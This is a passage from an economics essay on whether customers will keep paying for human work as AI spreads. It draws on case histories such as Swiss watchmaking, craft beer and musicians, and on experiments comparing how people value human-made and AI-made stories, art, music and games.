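For most of the twentieth century, Swiss firms dominated the trade in mechanical watches, which run on a spring and a set of tiny gears. A quartz watch, which keeps time by the vibrations of a crystal, is more accurate, has far fewer parts and takes much less skill to make. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, describes how the Swiss built a quartz prototype in 1962 but left mass production to the Japanese. In the 1970s the price of quartz watches fell by a factor of 100. By 1983 the historian David Landes thought the time of the Swiss master craftsmen had "come and probably gone".

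Employment did recover, though slowly:

| Year | Jobs in Swiss watchmaking |
|---|---|
| 1970 | About 90,000 |
| 1984 | Just over 30,000 |
| 1998 | About 33,000 |
| 2002 | 40,815 |
| 2013 | 57,300 |
| 2025 | 64,807 |

The figures for 1970, 1984 and 2013 come from the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, and those for 1998 and 2002 come from its older report (2005). The latest figure is from Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*. By 2025 the industry had regained more than half of the jobs it lost, but too late for most of the people who had lost them. A watchmaker laid off at 40 in 1975 was 63 in 1998, when the industry still employed hardly more people than at its low point.

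The Swiss share of world watch exports by value fell from 55 per cent to about 30 per cent in a decade, then returned to 55 per cent by 2008. Switzerland made only about 2 per cent of the world's watches that year, so the recovery depended on high prices. The average export price was $2,612 for a Swiss mechanical watch, $211 for a Swiss quartz watch and $2 for a Chinese watch. Only one in six Swiss-made watches was mechanical, but these brought in over 70 per cent of the money.

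Raffaelli studied 700 of the firms' advertisements in trade journals from 1970 to 2008 to see how they had won buyers back. Before 1983, 71 per cent made claims about how useful the watch was or how well it worked. After 1990, firms wrote much more about status and their own past. The share of advertisements giving the company's founding date rose from 5 to 28 per cent. Mechanical watches appeared in 8 per cent of the advertisements in 1984 and 78 per cent in 2006.

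Advertisements show what sellers thought would work, and buyers may have had other motives. But the director of the Horological Society of New York gives a similar account in Scientific American's *How a lost 1812 wristwatch sparked a 200-year race in precision engineering*, saying that people buy fine watches for the same reasons they buy art or classic cars. Quartz watches kept better time, so people who bought mechanical ones must have wanted something else.

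### Mechanical but not handmade

Human labour was only part of what buyers of mechanical watches wanted, and perhaps a small part. A mechanical watch doesn't have to be assembled by a watchmaker. In 2013 Swatch introduced one with a 51-part movement, and Swatch Group's *Swatch Sistem51* describes its assembly as fully automated. A special edition cost $150 in 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

Machines also do much of the work on expensive watches, as the anthropologist Hervé Munz discusses in Swissinfo's *What makes modern luxury watchmaking tick?* He interviewed more than 150 Swiss watchmakers. One famous high-end brand made about 3,000 watches a year in 1992 and later more than 40,000. Only a few artisans could once make a tourbillon, an intricate balancing mechanism, but firms have since automated that too. Engineers set up the processes, and operators with little training run them.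 Some qualified watchmakers told Munz that their skills were becoming less useful, and many thought the new operators kept their pay down. The brands prefer not to talk about the machines because they market their watches on craftsmanship and rarity.

In *The Comeback of the Swiss Watch Industry on the World Market*, Donzé (2011) gives more weight to marketing and cheaper production than to the surviving craft tradition that many accounts credit for the industry's recovery. The study covers Swatch Group, the largest Swiss watch company. Between 1984 and 1987, three of its most prestigious brands, Omega, Longines and Rado, stopped making their own movements. A sister company made them instead, with fewer models, interchangeable parts and more automation. The evidence comes from one company, but that company employed more than a quarter of the industry's workers in 1990 and supplied parts to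 most of its competitors.

The workers have gained less than one might expect from the export figures. Aubert's *Enquête sur l'horlogerie* (2023) found median pay of 31.30 francs an hour among 4,712 production and logistics staff surveyed in the canton of Neuchâtel, or about 5,400 francs a month for a 40-hour week. The median for all Swiss jobs was 7,024 francs a month, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *En 2024, le salaire médian s'est élevé à 7024 francs bruts* (2025). Aubert left out office staff, so the median for the whole industry is probably higher.

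Swiss watch exports came to 25.6 billion francs in 2025, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*. That is about 395,000 francs for each person the industry employed, or six times a typical production worker's yearly pay. Gold, gems and other materials account for some of the difference, but a good deal of it probably goes to the brands' owners. If customers pay for a famous name and a limited supply, the owners can collect that money whether people or machines make the watches.

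Swiss firms are still moving towards making fewer, more expensive watches. Faurote (2026) reports in *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* that they exported 43 per cent fewer watches in 2025 than in 2016 but earned 34 per cent more from them. This shift does not always help workers. Grosjean (2026) reports in *Schock für Uhrenindustrie im Jurabogen* that Zenith wants to make only luxury watches and cut half of its 200 jobs in Le Locle.

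### Craft beer

The United States had more than 4,000 breweries in the 1870s and fewer than 100 in the late 1970s. Prohibition closed many of them, and large brewers with faster bottling lines and national advertising later drove out most of the rest. There are now nearly 10,000. According to the Brewers Association, the small brewers' trade body, craft breweries employed about 197,000 people in 2024, made 13 per cent of the country's beer and took about 25 per cent of the money spent on beer.

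Craft beer costs about twice as much per pint as other beer, but the difference is not purely a premium for human work. Drinkers buy a larger share of craft beer by the glass in bars, where all beer costs more. The Brewers Association also defines a craft brewer by size and ownership and does not require brewing by hand. A firm can qualify while making six million barrels (about 700 million litres) a year.

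Small breweries use pumps, steel tanks and canning machines much as large ones do. They need more workers per pint largely because a small tank takes about as long to watch over as a big one. Many of their employees serve customers in the brewery's own bar instead of brewing. These jobs often pay little before tips, and some probably replaced jobs in other bars.

Many drinkers turned to craft beer because they wanted flavours that the large brewers did not sell. Like the tailor's customer with the 48-inch chest, someone who wants a sour cherry beer wants something unusual and doesn't necessarily prefer human work. Big plants are best at making enormous batches of one lager, so small firms served the unusual tastes. If an automated brewery could switch recipes cheaply, it could serve those tastes too. Some customers also like to support a local, independent owner, but that owner could buy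 the same machines.

The revival may already have peaked. Craft breweries made about 4 per cent less beer in 2024 than the year before, and more of them closed than opened.

### Bespoke tailoring

Imas lists bespoke tailors and craft brewers among the relational jobs that already exist and are growing, but the long-run record suggests that tailoring has shrunk in America. The 1910 census counted roughly 200,000 tailors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts around 20,000 on employers' payrolls, in a category that includes dressmakers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many tailors in 1910 worked in factories and many today work for themselves. But the population has more than tripled since then, so any adjustment would have to be huge to turn the fall into a rise.

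High prices on Savile Row don't make the people who sew the suits rich. A £3,000 suit that takes 50 hours of hand work brings in £60 an hour, which has to cover cloth, central London rent and the firm's profit as well as wages. In the United States, median pay for tailors and dressmakers is well below the median for all occupations.

Tailors fit Imas's idea better than watch factories do, because the customer meets the person who measures him and pays for many hours of that person's time. Tailors also use machines, typically for the long straight seams. It is hard to tell how many of their customers come because they want a tailor to do the work rather than because they want clothes that fit well.

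### Musicians

Ozimek's favourite example is the player piano. Edwin Votey invented it in 1895, and it played from a paper roll while someone pumped the pedals. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, while the player piano has almost disappeared. Recorded music was a much stronger competitor to live musicians than the player piano, but Ozimek finds that over 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since at least 1850.

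This record looks less impressive after accounting for population growth. A reader of Ozimek's post pointed out that the United States has over four and a half times as many people as in 1900, but only about two and a half times as many musicians. The number of musicians per head has therefore fallen by around 45 per cent, slightly less than the halving the reader described.

Ozimek conjectures that the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer, though he says evidence is hard to find. Americans are several times richer than they were in 1900, yet there are fewer musicians per head. This does not refute Ozimek, because amplifiers let one band play to 50,000 people, so spending on live music can grow without more musicians. But it does mean that rising demand for live music has not created jobs as fast as the population has grown.

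The number of musicians is also a poor measure of how well they live. Their median pay is around $40 an hour, but so many work irregularly that the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish a yearly figure.

Cinema musicians fared far worse than bar pianists. In the late 1920s roughly 20,000 Americans accompanied silent films. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised sound to a full-length film in 1927, their union set up the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a campaign against "canned music". Most of the jobs still disappeared within a few years. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), an Economic Innovation Group interview with Ozimek about his essay, he agrees that this job is "long gone".

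Audiences had enjoyed live accompaniment for decades, but that preference did not protect the musicians' jobs. One reason may be that people in a cinema look at the screen, whereas people in a concert hall can watch the musicians. Sound also brought speech, which improved films in a way no pianist could. This fits Trammell's argument that new products can draw customers away from human work they still like.

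Ozimek's example from painting concerns a preference for one artist's work, which is narrower than a preference for human work. In 2008 a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million turned out to be a forgery, and the owner was unhappy although it looked exactly like the real thing. The forger was human too, but the owner had wanted a painting by Picasso, and that preference does not help other people who can paint.

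### Waiters and travel agents

Both of these occupations are still large enough for Ozimek to call them survivors, but both have shrunk.

| Occupation in the United States | Earlier number | Latest number | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiters' jobs | About 2.6 million in 2019 | 2.3 million in 2024 | About $16 an hour, including tips |
| Travel agents | About 124,000 in 2000 | 67,500 | About $23 an hour |

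For comparison, the median for all American employees is about $24 an hour.

In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's introduced Ziosk tablets, which let customers order and pay from their seats. Ozimek writes that in theory the waiter's job "has been fully automated for over a decade", yet 1.9 million people still do it, a number he describes as slightly below its peak. He counts people, while the table counts jobs, and some waiters have more than one. The number of jobs has fallen by about an eighth since 2019, though probably more because of the pandemic than the tablets.

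A tablet can take an order, but it can't carry plates to a table, clear them away or mop up a spilt drink. Most waiters may have kept their jobs because restaurants had no cheap machine for the rest of the work. Serving robots would be a better test than tablets of whether customers prefer human waiters.

Some of Ozimek's other evidence is harder to explain this way. At Olive Garden, where customers can order and pay on a tablet, a waiter still greets them and checks on them during the meal. The most expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets, and their staff pull out chairs and advise on wine. Ozimek once visited one where two men did nothing but open the door and greet customers by name. Diners there clearly pay for attention, but they can buy so much of it partly because waiters earn far less than diners do.

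Ozimek also mentions the closure of a local bar where customers poured their own beer. Ordinary bars often close too, so one failure is weak evidence.

The number of travel agent jobs fell by almost half after airlines and hotels began to sell online. The true fall was probably larger, because the later figure includes the self-employed and the earlier one does not. Most travellers evidently did not value dealing with a human agent enough to pay for it once they could book a simple flight themselves. Those who still use an agent often want help with a cruise, a honeymoon or a trip through several countries, so much of the remaining work seems to be handling unusual cases. An AI system that could plan such a trip and sort out a missed connection would compete for this work.

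### More baristas at Starbucks

Imas opens his essay with Starbucks because coffee is easy to standardise. The company had cut staff in its shops and automated more of the work, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said more customers were staying because of better seating, ceramic cups and handwritten messages from baristas, and concluded that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction".

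The reversal is good evidence that Starbucks had cut too many staff for the equipment it had, but weaker evidence of a human premium, because the company changed several things at once. Customers who stay for comfortable chairs aren't paying for a barista, and extra staff shorten the queue, which a faster machine could also do. Handwritten notes are closer to the human premium Imas describes, since a printed note would hardly have the same charm, but each takes only a few seconds of labour.

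A stronger test would compare what customers pay at similar shops that serve equally good coffee equally fast, some with machines and some with people. The Starbucks case also doesn't show that the job has become more valuable to baristas, because the company can decide it needs more of them without having to pay each one more.

### Trades that nobody revived

These histories suffer from survivorship bias, because people tend to notice the trades that survived and can't interview anyone from those that vanished. Raffaelli chose Swiss watches because they came back, and mentions fountain pens, trams, organic wine and vinyl records as other old products that did. Since all of these examples were selected for their revival, they don't show how likely a revival is.

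Handmade furniture is a more typical case. Craft fairs sell some, but Ozimek concedes that factories make the vast majority of furniture. Imas replies to examples like this that most households were too poor to choose a craftsman's chair over an adequate machine-made one at a fraction of the price, and that demand for human work should return as they get richer. Demand for Swiss watches roughly followed this path, but demand for handmade furniture has not, although millions of Americans can now afford a handmade table. Imas could say that they are still not rich enough, but then the history of crafts can hardly be evidence against his theory, so it should not be treated as evidence for it.

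Starting from a full list of occupations avoids the bias. The economist James Bessen looked at 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found only one, lift operator, that had since disappeared mainly because of automation. But an occupation passes this test however few people still work in it, so travel agents and tailors would both pass. Because nearly every occupation passes, the test cannot show which ones customers want a person to do.

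The machine was also a poor substitute in many of these cases. A recording has no performer to watch, and a tablet cannot serve food. Quartz watches come closest to a fair test, because they kept better time and cost less, yet mechanical watches still recovered. But the makers of mechanical watches also automated much of the work.

Even a craft that has made a strong recovery can provide only a small share of a country's jobs. Watchmaking accounts for about 1.2 per cent of the 5.5 million jobs that the Federal Statistical Office counted in Switzerland at the end of 2025. In the United States, musicians, waiters, travel agents, craft brewery staff and tailors together hold fewer than three million jobs out of roughly 160 million. If all five occupations doubled, they would employ less than another 2 per cent of American workers. Ozimek and Imas would point to much larger fields such as teaching,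 nursing and care, but no machine has yet been able to do those jobs, so the history of those fields cannot show whether customers would still choose a person.

Ozimek accepts that customer demand alone may not keep wages up, because competition with AI could push what some people can earn below the least they would work for. He proposes redistributing some of the gains from AI, so that more people can afford human services, and paying a wage subsidy, in which the government adds to the earnings of low-paid workers. One reader objected that Americans fiercely oppose even the modest redistribution they have now. A subsidy would also make employment a poorer guide to what customers want, because a restaurant might hire a subsidised waiter whose full wage diners would not pay for.

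## Surveys and experiments on paying for human work

Someone who buys a mechanical watch pays for its brand, history and scarcity as well as the watchmaker's labour, so the price doesn't show how much the buyer values the labour alone. Researchers can isolate that value by offering people the same product and changing only what they say about who made it. They can also ask people which work they want humans to do. Many people express a clear preference for human work in such studies, but it often shrinks or disappears when they have to pay for it.

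### Jobs the public wants to keep human

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked 2,357 American adults which occupations they would let AI take over. Each person rated about ten of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was at the time and then imagining an AI that did the job better than a person and for less money (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). The second question is close to the test for a transitional niche.

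The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 per cent when asked to imagine better and cheaper AI. People therefore came to support automating about two-fifths of the occupations they had at first wanted to keep human.

Friis and Riley also used a scale from 1 to 7 to measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

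| Occupation | Repugnance score |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

People found automating about 12 per cent of occupations so repugnant that Friis and Riley class them as off limits to AI however well it performs. People also did not want to hand over roughly another 30 per cent, such as baking and running a nuclear reactor, though they found automating these less repugnant.

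The results fit Imas's list of relational jobs quite well, since people most wanted to protect care, therapy and spiritual leadership. But 12 per cent of occupations may not be 12 per cent of jobs, and the exact ranking is rough because each occupation got only about 25 ratings. Respondents also answered as citizens, not as customers, and a parent can object to robots in nurseries but still choose a robot nursery if it costs half as much. Riley notes in SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that the answers were hypothetical and that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening", so opinion could turn against automation as well as towards it.

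A moral objection to automating a job can protect it even if few customers would pay extra for a person to do it, because voters can ask for a law. Such laws would not necessarily help the workers who most need it. Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public resists automating tend to pay more than others.

Customers can also differ widely from the average answer. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants rated how much automation they wanted in different parts of life on a five-point scale. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51, yet 10 per cent of the answers for it were in favour of complete automation. The participants were unusually familiar with AI, so this share may not hold for the public. But if customers differ this much, therapists could lose a good part of their work even if most people still wanted a human therapist.

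### Love, uniqueness and unusual patients

Experiments can show why people want human work, which helps in judging how long the preference might last. In four studies reported in *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer described the same kind of product as handmade to some people and machine-made to others. People found the handmade version more attractive, largely because they felt it symbolically contained love. This explanation held up when the researchers accounted for beliefs about effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride.

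The effect depended on why people were buying. They were keener to buy handmade gifts than machine-made ones for people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to convey love than when they wanted whatever worked best. This preference could sustain demand for handmade wedding presents, but it gives people little reason to buy a handmade kettle for themselves.

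Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found a similar pattern in a 2021 paper that compared human with robotic labour. People preferred human labour more strongly for things that express something about their owner than for things they simply use. The researchers measured preferences and intentions to buy for products including posters, spectacles and tattoos. They explained that people want expressive things to be unique and expect human work to be more unique than robotic work. A desire for uniqueness protects human workers less than a desire for love does, because a machine could make every pair of spectacle frames different.

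Patients can prefer a human doctor because they think of themselves as unusual cases. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge tested this in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. Of the students told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, 40 per cent signed up, compared with 26 per cent of those told that a computer would make it. Both groups had been told that the provider was about equally accurate. The students were making a real choice, although no money changed hands.

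Longoni and colleagues say people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about a particular patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when people were choosing for somebody else, or when the AI only advised a human doctor.

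This preference combines the two reasons for keeping human work, because patients want a person to make sure their unusual cases are handled properly. It is a belief about how well machines perform, and it could fade if patients found that machines noticed what was unusual about them. AI systems already beat generalist doctors at diagnosing difficult cases from written records, so the belief may be outdated for some kinds of care.

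### What a label changes

Much of the research on AI and creative work varies only whether people are told that a human or an AI made the work. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, had professional content creators and ChatGPT-4 write advertisements and campaign messages. They also had each revise its work using the other's as a reference. People who did not know the source rated the AI's work above the professionals'. Telling people the source narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

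The labels raised the ratings of human work and left those of AI work unchanged. MIT Sloan summarises this as a bias towards human work without an aversion to AI. Sellers would therefore gain from labelling human work and lose nothing by labelling AI work. But the participants only gave ratings, so the study does not show whether they would have paid more for human work.

In other studies, the AI label does lower ratings. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments on creative writing, and Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* reports that people consistently gave lower ratings to passages with an AI label. The difference from advertisements could arise because readers may want a poem to express what its author felt, whereas an advertisement is meant to sell something.

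Researchers at Columbia Business School found that people valued paintings 62 per cent lower when the label said that AI had made them. The study used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of the same styles. A pretest confirmed that people generally couldn't tell which were which. The human label raised an image's value only when people saw it next to images with the AI label. If that holds outside the laboratory, a large supply of AI art could make some human art more valuable by giving buyers something to compare it with.

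Whether people show a preference for human work also depends on how researchers ask. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, 250 people rated artworks one at a time, and their ratings did not reliably show a preference for human art. In the other, 102 different people had to choose between two works, and they showed a preference for the human ones.

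A forced choice can pick up a very weak preference, so it is a poor measure of how much people would pay. Suppose everyone values a human-made print at £10.10 and an AI-made one at £10. Everyone would choose the human-made print if the prices were the same, but the AI-made one if it were 20p cheaper.

The preference for human work also varies within one industry, as studies of books show. *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books* reports an online experiment in which about 1,500 American adults preferred books described as human-written in every genre tested. NIM's *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market* adds that readers said they would pay more for human books, though the bias was smaller for non-fiction. The best explanation was how much effort people thought the author had made. Someone reading a gardening guide presumably cares less about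 the author's effort than someone reading a memoir.

### When there is no label

People often see a picture or hear a song without knowing who made it, so they guess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged which of 50 pictures a human had made. AI had made 26 of them. The median participant got 60 per cent right, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

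Participants also named their favourite picture, and 76.6 per cent of those who judged its origin thought a human had made it. When other participants judged the same pictures, they thought so only 54.6 per cent of the time. People may have enjoyed a picture more because they believed a person had painted it, or they may have taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human painter, and the data do not show which.

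Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and many of them believed a human had made it. A preference for human work may therefore bring no money to human artists, because buyers who lack a trustworthy label may pay extra for a picture that someone generated with AI. Certification schemes for human-made goods try to solve this problem.

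### When people have to pay

To measure what people would pay for a product, economists need a method that gives people no reason to overstate or understate the amount. In a common one, researchers ask each person for the most they would pay and then draw a price at random. If the price is below their limit, they buy the product at that price. Otherwise they keep their money. People do best by stating their true limit. For example, if a story is worth 30 cents to a reader and she says 50, she might have to pay 45 for it. If she says 10, she might miss the chance to buy it for 15.

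Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment with 654 Americans. Everyone read the first part of the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. The researchers led half of them to believe that Brown had written it and told the rest that ChatGPT had. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it.

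The label lowered the story's ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a score from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. It hardly changed how much readers would give up to read the ending.

| Effect of the AI label | All readers | The 37% who said they would pay more for human writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the story | 0.28 standard deviations lower | 0.5 standard deviations lower |
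| Time spent reading | About 2% less | 0.2 standard deviations less |
| Money offered for the ending | 1.1% less | Almost no difference |
| Work offered for the ending | 1.7% less | Almost no difference |

The second column is more surprising. These readers said they valued human writing more, and they rated the story much lower when they thought AI had written it. Yet they offered about as much for the ending as similar readers who thought Brown had written it.

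The experiment could easily have missed a modest human premium. Readers offered about 18 cents on average, and the margin of error allows for the AI label having lowered offers by about 2.5 cents, or 14 per cent. The readers had also already started the story, and someone who thinks less of a story may still want to know how it ends. A shopper deciding whether to buy an AI-written book might behave differently.

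In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games. In the first study, 296 people each redesigned three simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. In some rounds, another AI model wrote the instructions on its own. The same people then acted as customers and said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game instead of the basic one. They offered 47 cents on average for the AI's designs and 37 cents for the human ones.

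Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, followed by 549 new customers. The customers still paid more for the AI's games than for the professionals' games, and rated the AI's games as more creative. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the professionals had expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's.

To test for a human premium, Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers who had designed each game and told others nothing. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human ones when customers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference is well within the margin of error. Customers had noticed the labels and later remembered them correctly for 93 per cent of the games. In the larger customer study, telling customers that their money would go to the human designer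 also made no difference.

Given the margin of error, the results are compatible with a human premium of up to about 7 cents a game, which would roughly cancel the AI's advantage but not put human designers ahead. AI also wrote the code for every game, so the comparison covers only who had the ideas, and customers who value human-written code had no such game to choose.

Some experiments find that people pay less for work once they know AI made it. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, played people pop and electronic dance songs, some by humans and some by AI. Listeners liked the AI songs better on average, but were willing to pay less for them when they knew the source. Most of the drop came from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with only electronic dance music, telling listeners the source had made no difference. Perhaps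 the singer matters more to pop listeners than to people who mostly want a beat to dance to.

Art auctions have also provided little evidence that people will pay more for human work. For *The Creativity of AI* (2026), Prisse commissioned drawings and paintings from artists, had an image generator produce versions of them, and auctioned both. The AI's landscapes drew higher bids than the artists' landscapes. Lane, Pickard and Walker ran a laboratory art auction for *No silver lining* (2025) and concluded that consumers were indifferent to whether humans or AI made the art.

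With Timo Heinrich, the same economists then designed a larger test for the British public. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich et al. (2026) planned to give 1,068 people £12 each to bid for either art prints or mugs with a haiku on them. The highest bidder in each group of four would pay only the second-highest bid, so no one would have a reason to bid less than they thought the item was worth. Despite the earlier result, they predict lower bids for both prints and mugs when the work is by AI. Based on the spread of bids in the laboratory, the auctions were large enough to detect a difference of about 58p per item. The team's next paper, which the Hamburg University of Technology announced in July, frames the matter as a question (TUHH, *A Silver Lining?*, 2026).

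A premium too small for these experiments to detect could still support some kinds of human work. Suppose a novelist needs $30,000 to write a book, and AI novels that are just as good cost almost nothing. If readers will pay $1 more for a human author, 30,000 of them can support the novelist. A private tutor who needs $30 an hour has to find a student who will pay nearly $30 an hour more for a human, because no other customer shares the cost. Small premiums therefore favour popular authors and musicians, whose work can be copied. Teachers, carers and therapists would need customers with a much stronger preference for human work.

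### Exclusive prints

Exclusivity has the largest effects on real bids, and Imas uses it to explain why demand for human work might keep growing. Imas and Kristóf Madarász asked people how much they would pay for a product and told some of them that a random group of other people would not be allowed to buy it. Imas reports that this roughly doubled willingness to pay for the same product. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone, and exclusion was not a sign of quality because it was random.

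This experiment shows a desire for things others cannot have, but not a desire for human work. A factory could satisfy the first desire by making 100 handbags and destroying the mould.

Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. They varied how much AI had contributed, according to each print's description, and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints and 21 per cent to that of AI-generated ones. Imas bases the view that AI's work seems endlessly reproducible on this result.

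Imas later said in an interview that exclusivity made no difference for AI art. The two accounts would agree if the 21 per cent estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they suggest different prospects for human artists. If exclusivity adds nothing to the value of AI art, only human artists gain from it, whereas if it adds 21 per cent, AI sellers already get almost half the benefit that human artists do and might get more by proving that no other copies exist.

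The advantage is fairly small in money terms. Suppose a human print and an AI print would each sell for $20 as one of many copies. As the only copy, the human print would sell for $28.80 and the AI print for $24.20, a difference of $4.60. The artist would earn more by selling two ordinary copies, for $40 in total, than by selling one exclusive copy. Exclusivity therefore helps most with things that are hard to copy anyway, such as an oil painting or an evening with a particular chef.

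### Why people say one thing and pay another

Part of the explanation is that stating an opinion costs nothing. Among Abel and Johnson's readers who said they would pay more for human writing, 81 per cent said it was more meaningful and 64 per cent said they cared about writers' livelihoods. These beliefs may be sincere, but one reader's 18 cents makes almost no difference to an author's livelihood. Someone could reasonably support public funding for writers and still buy the cheaper book.

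Ratings and payments also measure different things. Abel and Johnson asked whether the narrator sounded authentic and whether the story deserved to appear in a top literary journal. A reader can answer no to both and still enjoy the story. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated answers from four AI models and then bid for access to them, and the ratings of aesthetic quality did not predict the bids. The experiment had no human-written answers, so a bias against AI cannot explain the gap between ratings and bids.

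The gap between ratings and payments may also be smaller than it looks. In Abel and Johnson's data, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings should lower the offers by only about 1.3 cents. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size, so its ratings and payments do not strictly contradict each other. They suggest that even a marked dislike of AI authorship may reduce what readers will pay by very little.

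People might pay more when others can see what they buy. All of these offers were private, as Abel and Johnson point out. People don't usually display the ending of a short story or a minute of a computer game. The handmade and expressive products in the earlier studies are more like a painting that hangs on a wall or a gift whose recipient may ask where it came from.

The experiments with payments also provide little evidence about most of the jobs Imas has in mind. They tested stories, songs, pictures and games, which people enjoy without the maker in the room. A patient who wants a nurse to hold her hand is paying for the nurse's presence, and she can tell without a label whether a person is there. Imas proposes comparing a service with and without a person, which would test this, but the comparison has been hard to make because equally good machines did not exist.

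### Whether the preference fades with familiarity

If people dislike AI work mainly because it is new, the human premium should shrink as they get used to it. Abel and Johnson found that the label's effect did not differ significantly with readers' familiarity with AI or with their age. It also seems unlikely that novelty made AI stories more appealing, because fewer than 1 per cent of readers said they would pay more for one out of curiosity.

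Resistance to AI music does not seem to have declined steadily. In surveys by Friedrichsen and colleagues in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, most people were not averse to AI music. By 2024, when listeners could hear plenty of it, an AI label reduced what they would pay for some songs. The questions were different, so the results don't prove that attitudes hardened.

Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people find the moral implications of AI art harder to accept once they understand how it is made. It also describes a Christie's auction of AI art in early 2025. More than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the models on copyrighted images without permission, yet the sale raised over $700,000, more than the auction house had estimated. Objections to the training data could also disappear if developers paid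 the artists.

Other moral objections look more durable. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who opposed it said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. They may be wrong about that, as Abel and Johnson's readers were wrong about what they would pay. But their answers match Friis and Riley's finding that a small group of occupations stays off limits to machines no matter how capable the machines are.

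The preference for human work may therefore fade at different speeds depending on the reason for it. Patients who fear that a computer will overlook what is unusual about them can lose that fear after a few good diagnoses, but better machines give people no reason to stop wanting a gift to carry another person's affection.

Comparing people who know AI well with people who don't is a weak test of either prediction, because those who dislike AI tend to avoid it. A better test would follow the same customers for years, with real prices, as they get used to AI teachers and carers. Even that would miss children who have had an AI tutor since they learned to read, whose preferences matter most in the long run.

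## Household spending and marketplace data

Experiments can isolate the value buyers place on human work, but most involve one small purchase. Household budgets cover everything people buy but rarely show why they buy it. Marketplaces that sell human and AI work side by side come closer to showing which kind buyers want.

### How richer countries change what they buy

Incomes and prices usually change together, so it is hard to tell which of them moves workers from farms and factories into services. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separate the two using about 42 years of data from each of 39 countries. Their formula for employment in services (S) relative to manufacturing (M) is

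log(S/M) = (1 − σ) log(p) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) log(C) + a constant for each country.

The term with p, the price of services relative to manufactured goods, is the price effect. The term with C, real consumption, is the income effect. ε is above 1 if people shift towards services as they get richer. Comin and colleagues estimate σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper, at 0.57. At that value, if the relative price of services doubles, people buy fewer of them, but spending on services still rises by about a third relative to spending on manufactured goods.

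Within countries, prices account for 27 per cent of the model's predicted shifts between manufacturing and services, and 2 per cent of its predicted shifts between farming and manufacturing. Comin and colleagues therefore attribute over 73 per cent of the change to rising incomes. Imas's figure of over three-quarters comes from the version of their paper published in 2021.

Both figures are shares of what the model predicts. Beyond each country's long-run average, the model explains only 29 per cent of the variation in the sizes of the three sectors. Timo Boppart, who studied the United States with a different formula, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to Boppart's formula, in which buyers respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows.

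The results support Imas's account of why farming shrank, but they are weaker evidence about the future of services. At Dutch incomes in 2000, the estimated income elasticity of services was only 1.04. If it stayed at that level, a tenfold rise in spending would increase services' share of spending by about a tenth. Services also include bank accounts, phone contracts and streamed films, which need little human contact.

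### Labour-intensive goods

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, uses much finer categories and measures how much of each good's price pays for work across the whole supply chain. For a restaurant meal, this includes the pay of the cook, the lorry driver and the people who grew the vegetables. Hubmer then combines these figures with household spending surveys to find the labour content of what each household buys.

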